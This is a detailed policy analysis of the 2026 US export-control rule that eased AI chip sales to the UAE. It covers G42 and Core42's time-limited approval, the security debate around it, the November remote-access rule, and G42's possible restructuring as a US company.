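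BIS did not define "U.S. company" in the rule, as Squire Patton Boggs points out. The term could depend on where a company is incorporated, where it is headquartered or who owns it. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the term to mean "U.S.-headquartered", but BIS used that phrase for the eight American firms and different words for G42 and Core42.

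The approval expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect on 10 July 2026. The published rule gives that date in both the preamble and Note 2, and the version in the regulations gives it too. Egan and colleagues put the deadline four days too late, on 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule was published on 14 July.

### How to apply, and when

A company that wants to join the approved list, or to stay on it, asks BIS for an advisory opinion. Exporters ordinarily use this procedure to ask what a provision of the EAR means, or whether a particular sale needs a licence and would be likely to get one. The applicant writes by post, email or through the BIS website. It describes the parties and the intended use, and gives the model and classification of each item along with any technical literature. According to BIS, an advisory opinion does not oblige it to issue a licence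 later.

These instructions suit a question about one shipment better than a request for standing approval. BIS has written a separate section of the regulations on applying to join two other approved lists, one of chip designers and one of firms that assemble and test chips, but has not written one for the UAE list. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the new process "undefined" and notes that BIS has not explained what an application should contain. Latham & Watkins suggest that applicants send documents on their compliance programme, their organisational structure and how they will use the goods.

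The criteria for chips are slightly unclear. For STA, BIS promised to judge each request individually, looking at what approval would mean for American security and diplomacy and at how well the applicant can comply with the rules and has done so in the past. The preamble's discussion of AI chips repeats the procedure but not the criteria. It would be odd for BIS to apply a laxer test to chips than to satellites, and Greenberg Traurig assumes the same assessment covers both. G42 would presumably rely on the security system it has already built.

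The Secretary of Commerce makes the decision after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no role in the process, although Commerce, State and Defense must all agree on some much smaller decisions, such as when an exporter asks BIS to confirm that a component was not "specially designed" for a controlled product. Pentagon officials who are sceptical about G42's break with China may still be able to make their case through the White House.

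The Secretary has 30 days from receiving a request to decide, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. If G42 applied on 2 March 2027, the decision would be due by 1 April and the notice by 6 April, the day the current approval expires. Applying after about 2 March therefore risks a gap in approval, even if BIS meets its deadlines and the Secretary approves the request.

In practice, 2 March is already late. The July rule does not specify whether the days are calendar or working days. Calendar days are the natural reading, because the general provision on timing, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* (1996), allows 30 calendar days. If BIS counted working days, the last safe date would be 16 February. BIS might also ask for more information, or argue that the period had not begun because the request was incomplete.

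Under the rule, a pending application does not extend the old approval, and silence from BIS after 30 days does not count as consent. If BIS answers a newcomer favourably, it promises only to "initiate the process" of adding the company to the list and sets no date for finishing it. G42 and Core42 may be better placed, since they are already on the list and a notice from BIS would satisfy Note 2. An exporter might still prefer to wait for the amended text.

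### What a lapse would mean

If the approval lapsed, American suppliers would again need a licence from BIS for every new sale of advanced chips to G42 or Core42. BIS could refuse, limit the number of chips or impose security conditions as it did in November 2025. G42 might still be able to use any unused part of the November 2025 allowance, but BIS has not published the terms of that licence or said when it expires.

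BIS made no promise about how it would treat such applications. After a lapse, MGX would have a published commitment to favourable review, but G42, which the rule had treated better until then, would not. The regulations still contain the AI Diffusion Rule's national caps on chip licences, though BIS officials have had instructions since May 2025 not to enforce that rule. The most likely outcome is a return to the kind of case-by-case bargaining in which G42 waited six months between approval and the UAE's first confirmed delivery.

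Shipments in transit would be a more immediate problem. When BIS tightens a control, it often includes a savings clause that lets goods already on their way arrive under the old terms. The July rule has no such clause for the April expiry. A supplier with servers in the air on 6 April would have to ask BIS or hold them outside the UAE, so careful suppliers would probably stop shipping some days earlier.

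A lapse would also affect chips already in the country. The licence requirement covers transfers within the UAE as well as imports, and in export law a transfer means a change of end user or end use, even if the machine stays where it is. G42 could no longer take over advanced chips from another company in the UAE without a licence. It could still pass chips to Microsoft or Oracle without one, because their approvals do not expire. It would still need a licence to pass them to Khazna, as it does now.

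BIS did not address in the rule what would happen to the chips already running in G42's data centres, and this is the largest question the text leaves open. The licence requirement applies to exporting, reexporting and transferring a chip, and a company that keeps using a chip in its own data centre does none of these. On that reasoning, G42 could keep operating everything it had lawfully received before the deadline.

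In guidance of 31 May 2026 on chips for companies with Chinese parents, the Bureau of Industry and Security told bona fide data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips "until further notice". The July rule contains no such assurance. The omission may mean little, because in May the bureau was reassuring operators who feared that their chips should have had a licence in the first place, whereas G42's would have arrived legally. But the guidance does not cover a lapsed UAE approval, so G42 could not safely rely on it.

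Replacing a failed chip in an existing cluster would need a licence, because the replacement is a new export. According to the eCFR, the requirement also covers certain software and technology for the controlled chips and computers, so some updates and technical help from suppliers could need a licence too. G42 could probably keep using its existing machines after 6 April, but it would find them harder to repair and could not add to them without permission.

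The eight American companies would lose nothing. Oracle and OpenAI could still bring chips into the UAE for their own use, including for Stargate UAE, as long as they were the ultimate consignees and end users, not G42. If an American company's chips were in a building that G42 owns and helps to run, BIS would have to decide whether G42 counts as an end user. The rule gives no guidance on these shared sites. The question doesn't matter until the approval expires, because G42 and the American companies are all on the list until then.

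## Core42's claim that the upgrade strengthens AI security

The July upgrade did nothing to strengthen the serious security system that G42 has built for its data centres. BIS gave up the power to attach security conditions to each sale to G42, so several of the company's legal duties became voluntary. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's subsidiary Core42, is probably right that G42 will keep the system anyway. A second American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, has restored some of the lost limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

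### What Al Kaissi said

On 19 July 2026, nine days after the upgrade took effect, The National published a story by Combs whose headline attributed to Core42 the claim that the decision would strengthen AI security. Al Kaissi was answering commentary he considered "inaccurate". He made the argument in a social media post shortly after speaking at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual gathering of security officials and experts in Colorado, according to 商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary from Taiwan.

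According to 商傳媒's summary of the post, Al Kaissi said the UAE keeps the technology in a tightly regulated environment, presumably G42's Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). He said the US government and Microsoft had helped build its security and compliance measures, and that the better export status would not loosen them. He called the physical and digital safeguards "gold standard" and said they guard effectively against leaks.

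These points are reasons to think that the upgrade does no harm, but they do not explain how it would strengthen security, as the headline claims it does. An editor may have chosen the word "strengthen". 商傳媒 used a similar word about the AI supply chain in its own headline, without reporting any argument for it.

Neither headline names the commentators Al Kaissi had in mind. 商傳媒 mentions only a general worry that the upgrade could weaken the security of AI technology. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who served in the Trump and Biden administrations, had voiced that worry on 10 July, so he is a plausible target. Some press coverage was also wrong about what the upgrade did. Squire Patton Boggs pointed out on 14 July that BIS had widened access to licence exceptions and had not simply made military goods, satellites and AI hardware licence-free for the UAE.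 Al Kaissi would have been right to correct that mistake, but McGuire's warning is a prediction about risk, which is harder to dismiss as inaccurate.

At a private dinner in Washington on 1 June, with Commerce and State Department officials present, Al Kaissi said the key word for controlling sensitive technology was "verified", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026). He has also argued that security is not an afterthought in the Gulf's AI plans, as Gulf News' *The next global crisis* reports. Verification normally means that someone outside the company does the checking, and BIS made such outside checks harder in July.

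### Other reactions from the UAE and the industry

Emirati officials presented the upgrade as a reward for loyalty. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) says it "affirms and advances" decades of cooperation. As evidence of trust, Al Otaiba noted that the United States had already let the UAE acquire American civil nuclear technology and deploy its most advanced defence systems. He predicted more joint research and a stronger defence partnership, but did not claim that AI chips would be safer. The UAE Embassy likewise calls the upgrade formal recognition of the country as one of America's most trusted technology partners.

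Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chipmaker Cerebras, called it good policy to keep supportive countries "within our technology ecosystem", Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. Cerebras has a commercial interest in the policy because G42 is a customer. Nvidia and AMD did not respond to the reporters.

Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the upgrade for years, but earlier administrations feared that technology such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips could leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). No other Middle Eastern country, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the same status.

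### The full argument, reconstructed

A complete argument that the upgrade improves security would need more than Al Kaissi's post. Statements by American and Emirati officials, and the July rule itself, supply the missing parts. The reconstructed argument has four premises:

- Only approved recipients can get the chips without a licence.
- G42 monitors its own data centres closely.
- American officials in the UAE can check what happens to the chips.
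- The sales tie the UAE to American technology and keep Chinese technology out.

Only the premise about G42's own safeguards is clearly Al Kaissi's.

### Approved recipients and their customers

BIS still requires a licence for every company in the UAE outside the approved list, so a trading firm in Dubai cannot freely order the best chips and send them on to China. This makes smuggling harder than it would be under a blanket exemption. But the upgrade is no safer than the system it replaced, because before July everyone in the UAE needed a licence.

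The list also controls deliveries of chips, while much of the concern about China is about renting them. Customers who only rent time on G42's chips probably don't need to be on the list. Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that BIS had limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres through conditions in export licences, and that those limits disappeared along with the licences. Eastland and King report that McGuire predicted the UAE would become a world centre of AI computing but also "a backdoor for China". With no cap on G42's purchases, any weakness in its screening could expose far more computing power than before July.

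The best reply is that Part 744 of the EAR still applies. It controls dangerous uses and users, and BIS wrote in the Federal Register that being on the approved list does not override it. BIS first required licences under Part 744 for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries in November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In a legal note that Conventus Law (2026) reprinted, Egan and colleagues advise exporters to keep up their full checks on restricted parties, end uses, sanctions and record-keeping.

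Part 744 is a weaker tool than a licence, though. Many of its controls depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, so a customer who lies convincingly may obtain the goods, and BIS may not find out until much later.

In July, Part 744 as usually read also did not cover most renting of computing power by Chinese companies. Until the November rule four months later, little in American law would have stopped G42 from taking on such customers. McGuire and the Just Security article describe this as a risk, but neither reports that G42 did it.

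### G42's own monitoring

Al Kaissi's promise that G42 will not loosen its safeguards is credible in the short run. The company spent heavily on the RTE and has used it as its main selling point in Washington. Alex Trafton, who set up the RTE, also oversaw export-control compliance for ten G42 companies, according to AI Infra Summit. The April deadline gives G42 another reason to keep its safeguards, because a company that asks BIS for approval can expect BIS to look at its compliance record. G42 also has American customers to consider. OpenAI plans to run its models at Stargate UAE and is unlikely to want G42 to cut back on security.

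A Just Security article objects that G42 had to meet conditions set by BIS before July, and now mostly has to meet its own. If G42 stopped reporting security breaches to BIS next month, it would no longer be breaking a licence condition. BIS could end the approval, but that is a drastic penalty for a modest lapse, and officials may be slow to use it against a close military partner. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so if the Emirati government decided to put its own interests first, that would quickly become company policy.

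Leber and his co-authors also warn about the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. They fear that weights will be harder to protect now that the US government has less legal authority over the data centres where they might be stored. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put some advanced weights under export control, but in November BIS deleted the category it had created for them, according to Morrison Foerster. Protecting weights in Abu Dhabi therefore falls mainly to the American companies that own them and to whoever runs the data centre. OpenAI and Microsoft have strong reasons to protect their weights well, but they may still be unable to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, which would also be hard to do in Texas.

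The licence exception for security equipment is the only part of the July rule that makes data centres easier to secure, and it helps the American companies but not G42 or Core42.

### American officials in the UAE

The US government has stationed an export control officer in the UAE and has also vouched for the country in Congress. According to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Jacob Helberg of the State Department was asked about G42's former links with China and said they had ended "to the best of his knowledge". He added that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to address American concerns and that the US government had done "very thorough due diligence".

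Helberg's assurance is the strongest official support for G42, since he had access to intelligence that outsiders lack. But he was describing a more limited arrangement, under which G42 had a quota of chips that no longer applies. In the same testimony, he called the quota substantial and said he knew of no plans to authorise more chips beyond it.

A Just Security article argues that the US government now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver" in the Gulf. It is right about visibility and authority. American officers abroad need permission to enter a private data centre, and they have to ask for it unless a licence condition has secured it in advance.

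G42 would probably agree to an inspection, at least until April 2027, because refusing one while it waits for BIS to renew its approval would be foolish. BIS also keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm, and listed companies find it much harder to buy American goods. Suppliers must keep export records for five years, which can show how many chips they sent to G42 but not who later used them.

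### Ties to American technology

Supporters of the sales often use "security" in a broader sense than guarding a building, arguing that the United States is safer if other countries build their AI on American technology. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that letting the UAE buy powerful chips had been a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). David Scott, the strategy and safety chief of MGX, made the same case at the June dinner, saying that a country wins the AI race by spreading its technology so widely that everyone comes to depend on it. Al Otaiba said in May that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging".

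The claim has some merit. A G42 data centre full of Nvidia chips needs American software, spare parts and replacements for years, and the US government can threaten to withhold them. It would not have that leverage if the data centre used Huawei chips.

But the UAE had already chosen American technology over Chinese under the old licensing system. G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, and Huawei had little to offer as an alternative to American chips. The upgrade may have kept a frustrated partner from moving away from the US, but it did not cause the original break with China. Dependence on American chips also does not stop an Emirati company from renting them to Chinese customers. If anything, it makes the offer more attractive, because American chips are what Chinese AI companies find hardest to get.

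The Just Security article adds that the dependence is mutual, because the UAE will have more influence over American AI policy once American companies have put some of their largest data centres in Abu Dhabi. It found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the upgrade, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It mentions a reported promise that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington more oversight. It also questions whether the UAE has stopped hedging, since MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French AI company Mistral. That investment is poor evidence of a security risk, because France is an American ally and backing a French company doesn't bring China any closer to American chips.

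McGuire also objects that American companies already face an extreme shortage of AI chips, and that sales to the UAE will slow construction in the United States. This objection is fair when G42 buys the chips to serve Emirati or other foreign customers. It is weaker for chips that OpenAI or Microsoft will use, because an American company gets the computing power wherever the data center is.

### Whether old licence conditions still bind

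Any chips that Microsoft and G42 received before July 2026 arrived under licences with conditions. BIS did not mention those conditions in the July rule, but under a general provision of the EAR, section 750.7(i), once goods shipped under a licence can be exported without one, the old conditions no longer bind the exporter or any foreign buyer who agreed to them.

Under this provision, the conditions on G42's and Microsoft's chips probably ended on 10 July. The provision does not excuse earlier violations, so BIS could still act if G42 broke a condition in June. The chips also remain subject to the EAR, so G42 would need to check the rules again before passing them to another company.

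The provision does not revive old conditions if a licence requirement returns. If G42's approval lapses in April, BIS could attach conditions to new sales, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would probably stay free of them. That could change if BIS has obtained written promises from G42 that neither side has published, which is possible.

### What the November rule changed

On 19 November BIS closed part of the gap that the Just Security article had identified in the summer. The new rule requires a licence once a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Since a GB300 is much more powerful than an H100, this threshold is less than 2 per cent of the computing power of the 35,000 GB300s that BIS let G42 buy a year earlier.

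BIS put the new control in Part 744, as section 744.24. Being on the approved list does not override Part 744, so the control should apply to G42, Core42 and the eight American companies even while they can otherwise buy chips freely. It is the most important legal safeguard added since the upgrade, and it does not depend on the April deadline.

Morrison Foerster explain several features that matter for the UAE:

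- **Chips already delivered.** If G42 bought chips in August for Emirati customers and next year rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for the change.
- **Connected sites.** An operator must add up the computing power it supplies from data centres that share workloads as a single system. Separate sites each have their own threshold, so an operator with many unconnected buildings could supply much more in total.
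- **Existing customers.** A data centre that was already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- **Foreign-made equipment.** Building an American chip into a foreign-made server does not take it outside the control, however small its share of the server's value.

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also told data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. It threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE could therefore lose the upgrade it won in July, which gives its government its own reason to watch G42 and other operators.

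The rule still depends heavily on honest screening, because a Chinese company could operate through a foreign front company. The old licence conditions gave BIS more detailed control over particular data centres, but the new rule covers more data centres, including any that never had a licence.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS must now enforce the rule, four months after it loosened controls on the UAE. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold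 could still change.

BIS identified Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a high risk of diversion and imposed a new licence requirement on chips sent to them. American companies in those countries can avoid the requirement if their suppliers report the shipments. The UAE is not one of the five, and the July rule contains no similar reporting requirement for shipments to American companies there. In this respect, BIS asks for less information about chips going to the UAE than about chips going to Singapore.

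Singapore's case also shows that a diplomatic pledge may do little to protect a country from export controls. Singapore got the new licence requirement even though its officials signed a declaration that same week against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, alongside officials from the UAE, the United States and seven other countries (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

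The November rule leaves some doubt about whether exports of the most powerful chips to the UAE still need a licence. BIS used it to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, which had supplied the legal basis for that requirement. Morrison Foerster describe the restored requirement as covering Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the UAE is no longer in any of them. BIS very probably kept the UAE under the requirement by name, because it presented the five new countries as an addition to "the current license requirements", but exporters should still check the amended regulation. If the UAE had dropped out, the approved list and the April deadline would matter little for the chips G42 most wants.

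### Which safeguards are compulsory

The table assumes that BIS kept the UAE's licence requirement. "Old chips" are those that arrived under a licence before 10 July 2026, and "new licences" are those BIS might grant after a lapse.

| Safeguard | Rests on | Before 10 July 2026 | December 2026 | After a lapse in April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS review of each sale to G42, with limits on quantity | Law | Yes | No | Yes, for new sales |
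| Inspections, reports and notice of breaches | Law, through licence conditions | Yes | None for new purchases; probably ended for old chips | Possible under new licences; probably not for chips already there |
| Licence requirement for dangerous uses and Chinese-owned recipients | Law (Part 744) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on renting to Chinese companies | Law | Through licence conditions | Through the November rule, above the threshold | The November rule, plus any conditions in new licences |
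| Microsoft's right to audit G42's use of its technology | Contract | Yes | Yes, while the agreement lasts | Yes, while the agreement lasts |
| The RTE | G42's choice, with some parts required by licence before July | Partly compulsory | Voluntary, apart from promises to customers | Voluntary for chips already there; BIS could require it for new ones |
| The common operating picture, G42's proposed display of chip locations and use | G42's choice | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless BIS makes it a condition |
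| BIS's officer in the UAE | US policy and Emirati consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both governments agree |

Microsoft's audit right is useful because the company has engineers who understand the systems and has its own licence-free status to protect. But the US government is not a party to the agreement and cannot enforce it. Microsoft is also an investor in G42 and a customer of its data centres, so it has reasons to avoid a public quarrel.

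Every chip that G42 imports before 6 April arrives without security conditions and will probably remain free of them, even after a lapse. This gives G42 an incentive to buy as much as it can before the deadline, and the more it buys, the less BIS could regulate afterwards by returning to licences.

G42 could settle much of the dispute by making Al Kaissi's promise binding. It could offer to include the RTE, outside inspections and notice of breaches as written terms of any renewal, and to apply them to the chips it already has. BIS did not provide for such terms in the July rule, but it can refuse to renew the approval unless G42 accepts them.

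## Plans to make G42 an American company, July to December 2026

G42 executives have reportedly discussed selling a majority of the company to Americans, but by early December 2026 G42 had announced no sale. The July rule from BIS does not define "U.S. company", so it is unclear whether a sale is necessary. With four months left before the April 2027 deadline, an extension or a new approval from BIS looks more likely than a completed sale. Either would leave G42 under Emirati control, and BIS could later withdraw the extension or approval.

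### What the newspapers reported

The Wall Street Journal published the first account on 15 July. The summary above the Hindustan Times' syndicated copy, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026), says that G42 "has a plan to become a U.S. company". According to The Jerusalem Post, several people familiar with the discussions told the Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become a US company, owned primarily by US investors. This evidence is indirect because unnamed people were describing what officials had said about a company's intentions. The Jerusalem Post's account gives no buyer, price or date.

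Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), published in the Dubai newspaper the same day, said G42 was considering selling "some of its shares" to American investors and presented this as a sign of closer ties between the two countries. It did not mention a majority stake or a change of nationality. Just Security wrote that Emirati officials had reportedly "promised" American ownership. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Journal's sources described a plan, which is firmer than Al Bayan's account but weaker than a promise.

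On 3 September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was holding exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). Al Bayan did not connect the talks to the April deadline. It mentioned G42's expansion in Europe, where the company has a new subsidiary and has announced data centres in France and Italy. G42 may be seeking investors only because it needs the money.

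The next day Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to secure chips beyond April. TNW lists the options in Bloomberg's account as an American majority shareholder or a new vehicle set up in the United States. G42 had made no final decision. Its representative told Bloomberg that the company was concentrating on its long-term growth strategy and did not comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions. TNW points out that this is not a denial, but it also does little to confirm the talks, because companies give the same answer about talks that come to nothing.

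The September account was more specific than the July one but less firm. G42 had a plan in July, but seven weeks later its executives were still exploring options. By TNW's account, Bloomberg slightly overstated the requirement when it said G42 needs to change its corporate structure to keep its access, because BIS allows G42 to apply for a new approval instead. By early December neither G42 nor BIS had announced a buyer, a new structure or an extension.

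Raising billions of dollars would not necessarily give Americans a majority. Suppose, for illustration, that G42 is worth $20 billion and Americans already own a tenth of it. To reach half by buying existing shares, they would have to pay the present owners $8 billion for another 40 per cent. If G42 issued new shares instead, Americans would have to invest $16 billion, because the new shares would add to the total. In general, the new money must equal the company's current value multiplied by (1 − 2*s*), where *s* is the fraction Americans already hold. A share issue of a few billion dollars would therefore leave Abu Dhabi in control unless G42 is worth surprisingly little or its present owners also sell shares.

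### Three meanings of "U.S. company"

Whether G42 counts as American could depend on its incorporation, headquarters or majority ownership, and BIS's wording in the Federal Register does not settle which test applies. BIS reserved "U.S.-headquartered" for the eight approved American firms, and called G42 and Core42 "UAE-based" but MGX "UAE-headquartered". The variation may or may not be deliberate.

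Incorporation is the easiest test to pass. G42's shareholders could set up a Delaware holding company and exchange their shares for shares in it, probably within weeks. The EAR give some support to treating incorporation as the test, since they define a "U.S. person" to include any company organised under American law, whoever owns it. But it would be nearly worthless as a security condition, because a Delaware registration reveals little about control, as Sheikh Tahnoon has already shown. According to Senate Banking Democrats, entities associated with him, both called Aryam Investment 1, were set up in Delaware and Abu Dhabi before he bought into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

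Incorporating in the United States would not be enough for other parts of the US government. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks, looks at who controls the investor. CFIUS would still treat a Delaware parent controlled by Abu Dhabi as foreign, even if BIS treated it as American.

Morrison Foerster prefers the headquarters test, which best fits BIS's existing practice. BIS already uses headquarters to decide which companies count as Chinese under its chip rules, and it looks at the ultimate parent as well as the buyer. If it treated G42 the same way, an American head office would not be enough while the ultimate parent was based in Abu Dhabi. BIS would also have to decide who that parent is, which is awkward because G42 has several shareholders and its chairman is the UAE's national security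 adviser.

Majority US ownership is the meaning of "U.S. company" closest to what the newspapers reported. But officials reportedly said both that G42 would become a US company and that US investors would own most of it. The second statement would be redundant if "U.S. company" only meant American-owned. Majority ownership may therefore be a political assurance added to the legal condition, although a newspaper's paraphrase is weak evidence for this.

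American investors could own most of G42 without controlling it. Abu Dhabi could sell 51 per cent of the shares and keep special voting rights, a veto over major decisions or the power to appoint the chairman. American investment funds also often manage Gulf money. A serious ownership test would have to examine voting rights and the investors behind the funds.

The TikTok sale suggests that the Trump administration might be relaxed about this. Congress had required the app's Chinese parent to divest its American business, and President Trump said the new owners would be "Great American Patriots and Investors". MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, took a 15 per cent stake, as the Senate Democrats note. The comparison is limited, because the divestment law was aimed at foreign adversaries such as China, and the UAE is not one.

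Before selling anything, G42 could reduce the uncertainty by describing a proposed structure to BIS and requesting an advisory opinion on how the regulations apply to it.

### Four ways to restructure

| Structure | Incorporated in the US | Headquartered in the US | Majority American-owned | What Abu Dhabi gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US parent that Abu Dhabi still owns | Yes | Only if management moves | No | Some privacy and legal protection, but little control |
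| An American majority, with the head office in Abu Dhabi | No, unless it reincorporates | No | Yes | Most of the profits and, normally, control of the board |
| A new US vehicle for the chip business only | Yes | Possibly | Depends on the investors | All or part of its AI computing business |
| Core42 separated from G42 and made American | Possibly | Possibly | Depends on the buyer | Its main domestic cloud provider |

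Of the options, creating a US parent company would require Abu Dhabi to give up the least. G42's current holding company would become a subsidiary of an American one, with the same people in charge. American courts and regulators would have more power to demand documents, but Abu Dhabi would keep the profits and voting rights.

Becoming an American company could also bring G42 the better terms that the eight American companies have, which don't expire and which cover subsidiaries. If BIS accepted G42's new parent as a "U.S.-headquartered AI company" and added it to that part of the list, Core42 would be covered automatically, and Khazna probably would be too if G42 still owns most of it. But officials would be granting these terms for a change on paper, which would be hard to defend to Congress.

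Majority American ownership would match the reported plan. G42 would still fail the other two tests if it stayed incorporated and headquartered in Abu Dhabi, but BIS would find it hard to reject a company whose owners had sold control to satisfy the agency. Abu Dhabi would give up the most control under this structure, because American shareholders could replace the management and might disagree with Abu Dhabi about whether G42 should serve Emirati policy or make more money elsewhere.

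It is also unclear who would buy. According to TNW, a company so close to the Emirati state, chaired by a brother of the country's president, would be an odd thing for an American investor to control, and a sale would probably draw scrutiny in both Washington and Abu Dhabi. Microsoft and Silver Lake already own shares and know the company. Much of G42's value comes from Emirati government business, land and electricity, so any buyer would want guarantees that these would continue after the sale.

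The buyer would also take on the allegation that G42 helped China improve its missiles. The Financial Times revealed in October 2025 that a 2022 American intelligence assessment had made this allegation and named Huawei as the recipient of the technology. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration had considered putting G42 on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence for many American goods. A careful American board would want to see the intelligence, or at least get a government assurance about it, before buying control of G42.

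G42 could sell less of its business if it created a new American company. The approval concerns only advanced chips, so G42 could move its data-centre computing into the new company and keep its AI applications and consulting. But BIS's condition applies to G42 and Core42 themselves, and creating an American sister company would not make either of them American. The new company would need its own place on the approved list, and G42 would have to wait for that listing before moving existing chips into it, because a transfer to an unlisted company inside the UAE needs a licence.

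A joint venture majority-owned by Microsoft or Oracle may avoid this problem. It would be a subsidiary of an approved company that BIS already trusts, so it would presumably qualify at once, without a new application. G42 could hold the rest, giving up control of the chips but not of the whole group. Of the four structures, this version of the vehicle seems the best compromise between what Washington wants and what Abu Dhabi would be willing to give up.

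Separating Core42 from G42 looks less attractive. BIS lists Core42 under its own name, so an American Core42 could meet the condition by itself while G42's approval lapsed. But G42 is building Stargate UAE, and if it kept operating the machines there, BIS might treat it as an end user that needs a licence. Core42 also sells the "sovereign" cloud that keeps Emirati government data in the UAE. As an American company, it would be subject to the US Cloud Act, one of the laws that led G42 to build secure data centres.

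G42 would have to combine several changes to meet all three tests. A Delaware parent company with its management in the United States and a majority of American shareholders would meet them, but G42 would lose almost everything that makes it an Emirati company.

### Keeping access without a sale

The July rule allows G42 to ask BIS for a new approval under its present ownership, and BIS did not say that it would count Emirati ownership against an applicant. The procedure nominally takes about five weeks, and Abu Dhabi would not give up any shares. It might have to accept new promises on inspections or security, but that would be a smaller loss than losing the company.

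An extension is simpler still, because BIS only has to give notice before 6 April. G42 would not have to file anything, though it would surely lobby. BIS had apparently not moved the date by 26 August, when CustomsMobile last checked its copy of the regulations. A short extension would suit both sides if a sale were under way in the spring. G42 could keep buying chips while lawyers finished the work, and BIS could threaten to let the approval lapse if the talks stalled. However, Abu Dhabi would face the same demand again in a few months.

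Without either, G42 would return to ordinary licences, and BIS could limit quantities and set security conditions. This may be more tolerable than in 2025. BIS has promised favourable review to MGX and not to G42, but it would be strange for the agency to favour one company headed by Sheikh Tahnoon and obstruct another.

A lapse would also affect investment. Egan and colleagues say that companies on the approved list will have to make fewer mandatory filings with CFIUS when they invest in American businesses. Latham & Watkins link the lighter filing rules to licence exceptions such as STA, which G42 cannot use, so it may gain less than other companies. CFIUS's review of G42's stake in the American chipmaker Cerebras threatened to delay Cerebras's stock-market listing until the committee cleared the investment in March 2025.

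G42 has two other ways to limit the damage. American companies on the list can keep importing chips for the Abu Dhabi campus in their own names, with G42 supplying the land and buildings. G42 can also build abroad. As BIS was enforcing its rules in July, an Emirati company did not need a licence to receive advanced chips in France or Italy, where G42 has already announced data centres. Neither option would achieve Abu Dhabi's aim of making G42 a large owner of chips at home, but both weaken Washington's bargaining position in any negotiation over ownership.

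### What analysts expected

By the end of October, few analysts had publicly forecast which route G42 would take. Most law firms, including Morrison Foerster and Steptoe, set out the condition or the expiry date without estimating the odds. Their caution is understandable, since clients need to know what they may ship and a wrong political forecast could be expensive.

TNW comes closest to favouring a sale. It argues that nobody can finance a multi-gigawatt campus on access that the company must keep earning, and that ownership is the only structure that needs no renewal. The first point is strong, because lenders will notice that the approval lasts nine months while the campus will take years to build.

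The second point is legally wrong, because under Note 2 even an American G42 would need a notice from BIS. The eight American companies also have their access through a list that BIS can amend. Squire Patton Boggs describe the arrangement as "strictly administrative", which means the US government can revise it quickly. American ownership would make the approval politically harder to reverse, which may be enough for lenders, but it would not make the approval a permanent right.

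TNW also asks whether every national AI champion outside the United States will face the same demand for American owners. Squire Patton Boggs thinks BIS may again upgrade a country while approving companies by name, but finds nothing in the rule to show that it intends to. The nationality condition is even more specific, since BIS has imposed it on two related companies in one country.

On this evidence, the most likely outcome in April 2027 is an extension or a fresh approval, perhaps with a partial restructuring. G42 was still exploring its options in September, and a sale of control would require a valuation, a buyer willing to take the political risk and the consent of Abu Dhabi's rulers. An extension or fresh approval would require only a notice from BIS. The administration that granted the approval will also decide whether to renew it, and nothing public suggests that it regrets the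 upgrade.

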